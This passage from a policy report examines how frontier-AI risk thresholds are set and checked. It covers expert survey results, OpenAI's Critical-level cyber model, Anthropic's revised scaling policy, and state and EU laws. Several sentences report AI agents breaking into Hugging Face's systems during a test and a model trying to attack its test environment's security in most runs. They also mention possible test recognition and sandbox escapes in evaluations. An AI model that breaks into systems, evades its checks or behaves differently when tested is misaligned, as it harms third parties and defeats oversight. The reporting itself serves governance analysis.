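In its 2026 policy, Anthropic similarly asks developers for a "strong argument", which replaces fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of capability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer judge the argument.

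### Who should check, and when

The experts agreed most strongly that accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (M = 1.28), followed by state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Agreement fell to 0.46 for third-party auditors with or without accreditation, and that statement was among the survey's five most divisive. Respondents apparently did not think independence was enough, since a company that can hire any auditor can choose a lenient one.

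Respondents supported self-assessment even though they strongly feared that companies would play down risks (M = 1.44). The options were not mutually exclusive, so a respondent could want a company to test its own model first and an outsider to check the result.

Private-sector respondents were less keen to involve outsiders. Both they and the other respondents leaned towards notifying an independent body about a capability threshold, but the private sector leaned less strongly (0.5 against 1.333). The size of this gap is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.35.

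Respondents most wanted checks before deployment (M = 1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). Support was lower for checks after deployment (1.04) and during training (0.83), and lowest for checks before training (0.46). The last figure is surprising because the most frequently mentioned advantage of compute thresholds in the consultation was that they can be applied before a model exists. Respondents may have been thinking of capability tests, which can't be run until there is a model.

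An outside checker also needs access to information. Schuett and colleagues think it is still unclear exactly what verification requires, but they expect the checker to need details of the model, the company's test results, its safeguards and the thresholds.

### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

These questions were hypothetical for most companies in 2024. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August, it had said only that it could not rule this out.

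A model reaches the threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

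This is stronger evidence than most capability tests provide, because a successful attack leaves little doubt that the model can carry one out. Applying the word "many" took judgement, since OpenAI describes successes against a few well-protected systems and concludes from them that Astra could do the same to many others. That reading is cautious, and it delayed the company and left some customers without access.

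The consequences began before the announcement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, as well as before its release. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for these measures. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test, though Astra was not involved.

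OpenAI planned to release a public version of Astra with strong restrictions on cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first, followed by other people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

The company also tested Astra with prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts more closely.

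Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This result alone doesn't show whether Astra is better behaved or better at recognising a test.

OpenAI did much of what the experts wanted: it added safeguards, told the public and limited deployment. But the company itself decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Path to Astra* mentions outside testers but names no independent body that confirmed either conclusion. The decision about safeguards needed an outside check more, because OpenAI had a great deal to gain from calling its model safe to sell and little from calling it dangerous.

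### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the research organisation GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this meant pausing if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In 2025, Schuett and colleagues cited the policy as an example of a company already doing what the experts supported.

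Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that total risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

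But every developer can make the same argument. If each keeps going because it expects the others to, none will stop, even if all would prefer to.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
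- *Everyone else is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to continue is strongest. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

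Outside checking became more prominent as the promise to pause weakened. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer has to see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it alongside the board, has also had to approve its choice of reviewers.

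This has mattered more since 10 November, when Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold. About once a year, the company also commissions a review of whether it has followed the policy, but the review covers its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, a decision its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained ones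 for AI research.

A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't easily tell when a voluntary pause should end. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A threshold with fixed safeguards would have given others a standard for checking his judgement.

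### What the law requires

Few laws require a developer to tell anyone that a model has crossed a threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI required this for training compute until President Trump rescinded it. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the Act's condition for systemic risk.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

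Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will need audits. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter violations more than the penalty does.

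Developers will also have to report serious incidents. The bill as passed gave them 72 hours to inform the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. This duty begins after an incident, whereas the experts wanted companies to notify public bodies as soon as a model crossed a threshold.

The audits have a more basic limitation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a vaguer policy may therefore find its audit easier to pass. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, an auditor could have asked whether the company had trained or released a model without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, the auditor would first have to establish whether Anthropic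 was ahead of its competitors or whether they were all being careful.

An annual audit could also easily come after a model's release. OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra to confirming them. The law may still improve the companies' internal records and discourage them from ignoring their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the state's law during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

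In his November essay, Amodei called for a system closer to the one the surveyed experts preferred. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test advanced models, and regulators could block a model's release, or even its training or use inside the company, if they considered the risk unacceptable. Mathur describes this as a proposal for legislation. Illinois's auditors will have no comparable role in approving individual models.

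## Who should set thresholds, and what governments did at Paris and after

Of the survey's 98 statements, the invited experts disagreed most strongly with the claim that AI companies alone should set thresholds (M = -1.43). Two years later, companies still choose most of the capability thresholds in use. Governments planned at Seoul to identify shared thresholds, but there is no sign that they produced any. The laws that some of them have since passed rely mainly on training compute.

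### The experts wanted panels

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean agreement (M) |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |

In their questionnaire, Schuett and colleagues gave an example of such a panel, with members from governments, AI companies, academia, civil society and the groups that AI might harm.

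The fourth option is close to what had begun at Seoul, where companies agreed to set their own thresholds and governments planned to work on shared ones. Respondents opposed it even as a temporary arrangement. They may have doubted that it would stay temporary, because governments would find it easiest to adopt the companies' thresholds once companies had built their tests and safeguards around them.

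The statement about governments and companies setting thresholds together gave an example in which governments set the outer bounds and each company chooses its own thresholds within them. It was not among the survey's five most divisive statements, which is some evidence that its near-zero average did not come from a split between supporters and opponents.

Respondents did not want to exclude companies. A separate question asked who should provide input, and they supported every group it listed:

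- academic and research institutions (1.43)
- civil society organisations (1.28)
- intergovernmental organisations, such as the OECD (1.19)
- AI companies (1.12)
- the people most affected by the risks (1.04)
- the public (0.66)

Respondents were very worried about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (M = 1.54). Only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had more support. Suppose a government is deciding how much a model may raise beginners' success rate in the laboratory before extra safeguards apply. One company's best model raises it by three percentage points, and a rival's raises it by five. The first company would benefit from a threshold of four points, which would restrict only its rival, while the rival would prefer a threshold of six. Each company can give plausible technical reasons for its figure, and each knows its own model better than the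 government does.

A panel that includes both companies and people with no model to sell would at least hear objections to each proposed threshold, but its company members would still have a conflict of interest. Governments have conflicts of interest too, since they may want a company based in their country to succeed or may use its models themselves. That could be one reason respondents leaned against letting governments decide alone.

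The survey had no question about who would appoint a panel's members or how they would reach a decision. Companies could block any threshold that cost them money if every group had a veto, while under majority voting a government might have to enforce a limit it had voted against. Schuett and colleagues leave the process for creating panels to future research.

### Experts, the public and borrowed rules

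The consultation asked how governments or companies could identify thresholds. Twelve participants emphasised expert assessment, ten scenario planning, and eight public consultation. Another eight recommended existing risk frameworks and safety standards, such as NIST's framework, the EU's data protection law and the US health privacy law. Two thought companies should be responsible for assessing their own systems, under formal rules on corporate accountability.

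Of these suggestions, scenario planning can show which harms to look for, experts can estimate how likely those harms are, and public consultation can reveal what people will tolerate. Privacy laws can govern how a hospital handles patient records, but they contain no figure for when a general-purpose model becomes too dangerous. The participants who wanted several groups involved also hoped to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control.

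Some participants objected that members of the public, including those most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This worry is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a written biology test predicts success in a laboratory, but it matters much less for the value judgement about how much risk to tolerate. To meet the objection, a technical group could estimate the risk and a broader panel could set the limit. The panel would still depend on the technical group's estimate, and therefore on whoever chose that group's members.

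The experts also wanted countries to set their thresholds in similar ways as far as possible (M = 1.14), and one consultation participant called for global harmonisation. A developer that sells the same model in 50 countries would then have to pass only one set of tests, and could not avoid a strict country's threshold by moving to a lenient one. However, a shared threshold must be acceptable to reluctant governments, and a poor choice would affect every country that uses it.

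### First results

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett and Eunseo Choi presented preliminary results to the Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, so the OECD summary gives the arguments without attributing them.

Less than three months before the Paris summit, some members asked whether thresholds were the right tool at all, and said that thresholds would have to account for particular applications and sectors. Some also pointed to a large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure.

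Later in the meeting, members discussed how the group should handle its own disagreements. One suggested publishing the distribution of experts' opinions instead of seeking a consensus. The thresholds survey had done this. The approach reports a divided field honestly, but ministers who wanted a proposal would still have had to write their own.

### The session near Paris

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris in Palaiseau, south of the city. It was an official side event, and part of a scientific conference linked to the summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) gives the programme. Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division, presented the survey, and Trager moderated two panels:

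| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Why (or why not) thresholds? | Jan Brauner, EU AI Office; Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum; Malcolm Murray, SaferAI; Veronique Rouyer, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency; Peng Wei, aerospace engineer at George Washington University |
| Setting thresholds in practice | Lewis Ho, Google DeepMind; Jade Leung, UK AI Safety Institute; Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence; Maeve Ryan, Meta |

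The speakers came from governments, companies, academia and civil society, so the group resembled the stakeholder panels that the experts wanted, though none was there to represent the general public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers' account on the OECD.AI website, summarises the arguments but does not attribute them to individual speakers.

Participants disagreed about whether acceptable risk from AI can be expressed as precise probabilities, as it is in the nuclear and aviation industries. Some objected that advanced AI systems are new and keep changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that one system can do so many things that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason not to wait for decades of data,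 but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of estimating risks for a system with so many uses. A reactor does one job in one place, and an engineer can list most of the ways it might fail.

Several participants said it was difficult to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Developers have no agreed method for modelling how a capability might lead to harm, and the organisers link this to the variety in how developers set thresholds. Two companies could therefore tolerate the same risk and still choose very different capability thresholds.

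Participants also noticed that the companies' thresholds covered much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The organisers called this "an emerging consensus", but some participants warned against groupthink. Companies that read each other's frameworks may repeat each other's omissions. A standard of proof that suits one danger may also not suit another, because the evidence differs. Police and insurers have dealt with cybercrime for years, but nobody has much experience of harm from autonomous AI.

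Participants accepted that setting a threshold involves a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. They thought a precise probability could hide that judgement. A limit of 1 in 100,000 looks more scientific than calling a risk "low", but somebody still has to choose it over 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Participants therefore wanted governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public to keep discussing thresholds together.

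The session produced no proposed thresholds. It left open how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what to do when a system crosses one. The OECD had asked the public much the same questions the previous July.

### What became of the Seoul plan

When the Seoul summit ended in May 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in a UK government press release that companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In their own statement, the ministers were more cautious, expressing only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the French summit.

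The companies did part of what was expected of them. By the Paris session, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks with thresholds.

The Paris summit's main declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, contains no thresholds and does not mention the idea. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they give far more space to access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. The paragraph on trust and safety names one risk, to information integrity. The Seoul ministers do not appear to have produced a separate set of proposals either.

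CFG, the think tank that had asked the summit for interim thresholds, also wanted governments to agree that international thresholds were necessary, adopt common definitions and commit to creating national AI regulators by the end of 2025. The declaration contains none of these.

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission supported the declaration. The countries included China, which had not signed at Seoul, and 21 of the 27 that had. The six Seoul signatories that did not support it were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Reuters, the United States did not immediately explain its decision. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The declaration did not propose any thresholds, so neither country was rejecting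 thresholds by declining to sign.

According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months before the summit. The lack of a forum therefore does not explain the failure. The group was close to the kind of panel the experts had favoured, but its task was to look for points of consensus across all of AI governance, of which safety frameworks were only one part.

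Changes of government probably contributed. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, changed government about six weeks later. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and rescinded the American compute threshold on his first day. Ministers had also stated only an ambition, which they could drop without breaking a promise.

### The OECD after the white paper

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it published the white paper on 29 August 2025. Three of the six authors, Choi, Perset and Kasumi Sugimoto, worked at the OECD, but the paper reports research findings, not an OECD position. It recommends no specific threshold. Schuett and colleagues conclude that governments and companies "cannot – and should not" set thresholds alone, and that more research is needed.

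OECD members can turn such work into a formal Recommendation, as they did with the AI Principles. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments are expected to try to follow it. The OECD does not appear to have issued one on AI thresholds.

At the November 2024 meeting, Yuko Harayama, who headed a Tokyo support centre for the OECD's partner, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), proposed a 2025 project on red lines in high-risk industries. The project would have looked for limits that were technically achievable and politically feasible. One expert called the idea timely because the EU's bans on certain uses of AI were about to take effect, but also wanted to examine how bans might block useful applications. Members preferred to focus on scenarios of how AI might develop and affect different sectors, which they considered the group's particular strength.

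Civil society groups took up red lines instead, presenting the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 and to hold every developer of advanced AI to "shared thresholds". The Seoul ministers had planned to work on shared thresholds, but the campaign wants governments to enforce them.

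A civil society post on the OECD.AI website also argued for clear and enforceable red lines, but the site publishes outside contributors, so the post was not an OECD endorsement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a workshop on AI incidents that the organisation ran with GPAI and OECD experts in November 2025. Incidents are harms that have happened or nearly happened. Records of them are not thresholds, but could eventually help researchers choose thresholds by showing which AI abilities tend to precede harm.

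### What the law measures now

Several governments have meanwhile written their own rules:

| Rule | What triggers extra duties | Position it follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Compute as a first filter | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | The same figure, with instructions for counting | Compute as a first filter | Published July 2025; not binding |
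| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability | Capability thresholds | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Compute for reporting only | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Compute and company size, then capability | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
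| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute above 10^26 operations and company revenue above $500 million | Compute and company size | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | For audits, a frontier developer's revenue above $500 million | Company size | Mostly from 1 January 2027; audits a year later |

Compute is the most common trigger. Lawmakers use it much as Heim and Koessler proposed, to decide who has extra duties rather than to ban anything. The European and American compute thresholds still differ by a factor of ten.

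California has kept using compute thresholds despite criticism of them. SB 1047, the draft bill mentioned in the OECD's call, relied on compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, two days before the consultation closed, partly because he thought, like critics of compute thresholds, that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he still signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. SB 53 requires much less than the earlier bill, mainly published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, so it places a smaller burden on the developer of a harmless model included by mistake. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

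The Commission's guidelines address some of the problems with counting computation. Developers must count the computation used to refine a model and to generate artificial training data, as well as the main training run. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, so a small firm that fine-tunes a model to do something dangerous would normally fall well below the threshold.

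The EU's code of practice applies after the compute filter. Companies can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For each such risk, a company defines tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk or descriptions of how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company also allows a safety margin for uncertainty, as the surveyed experts wanted (M = 1.38). SB 53 similarly requires large developers to explain the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

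Governments have therefore set compute thresholds and left companies to set capability thresholds. This resembles the arrangement on which the surveyed experts were neutral, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies decide the rest. Something like a stakeholder panel helped write the European code. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere, but they let each company choose its own tiers.

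There is no evidence that the OECD's consultation influenced any of these rules. The EU and US compute figures predate the consultation. The Commission published its guidelines and the code in July 2025, the month before the white paper, which cites both. Brauner, of the EU AI Office, spoke at the session where Perset presented the survey, so the office did have a chance to hear the early results.

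None of the rules in the table sets a maximum probability of harm, which a risk threshold in the strict sense requires. California's SB 53 comes closest. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it gives no figure for how likely such an incident would have to be.
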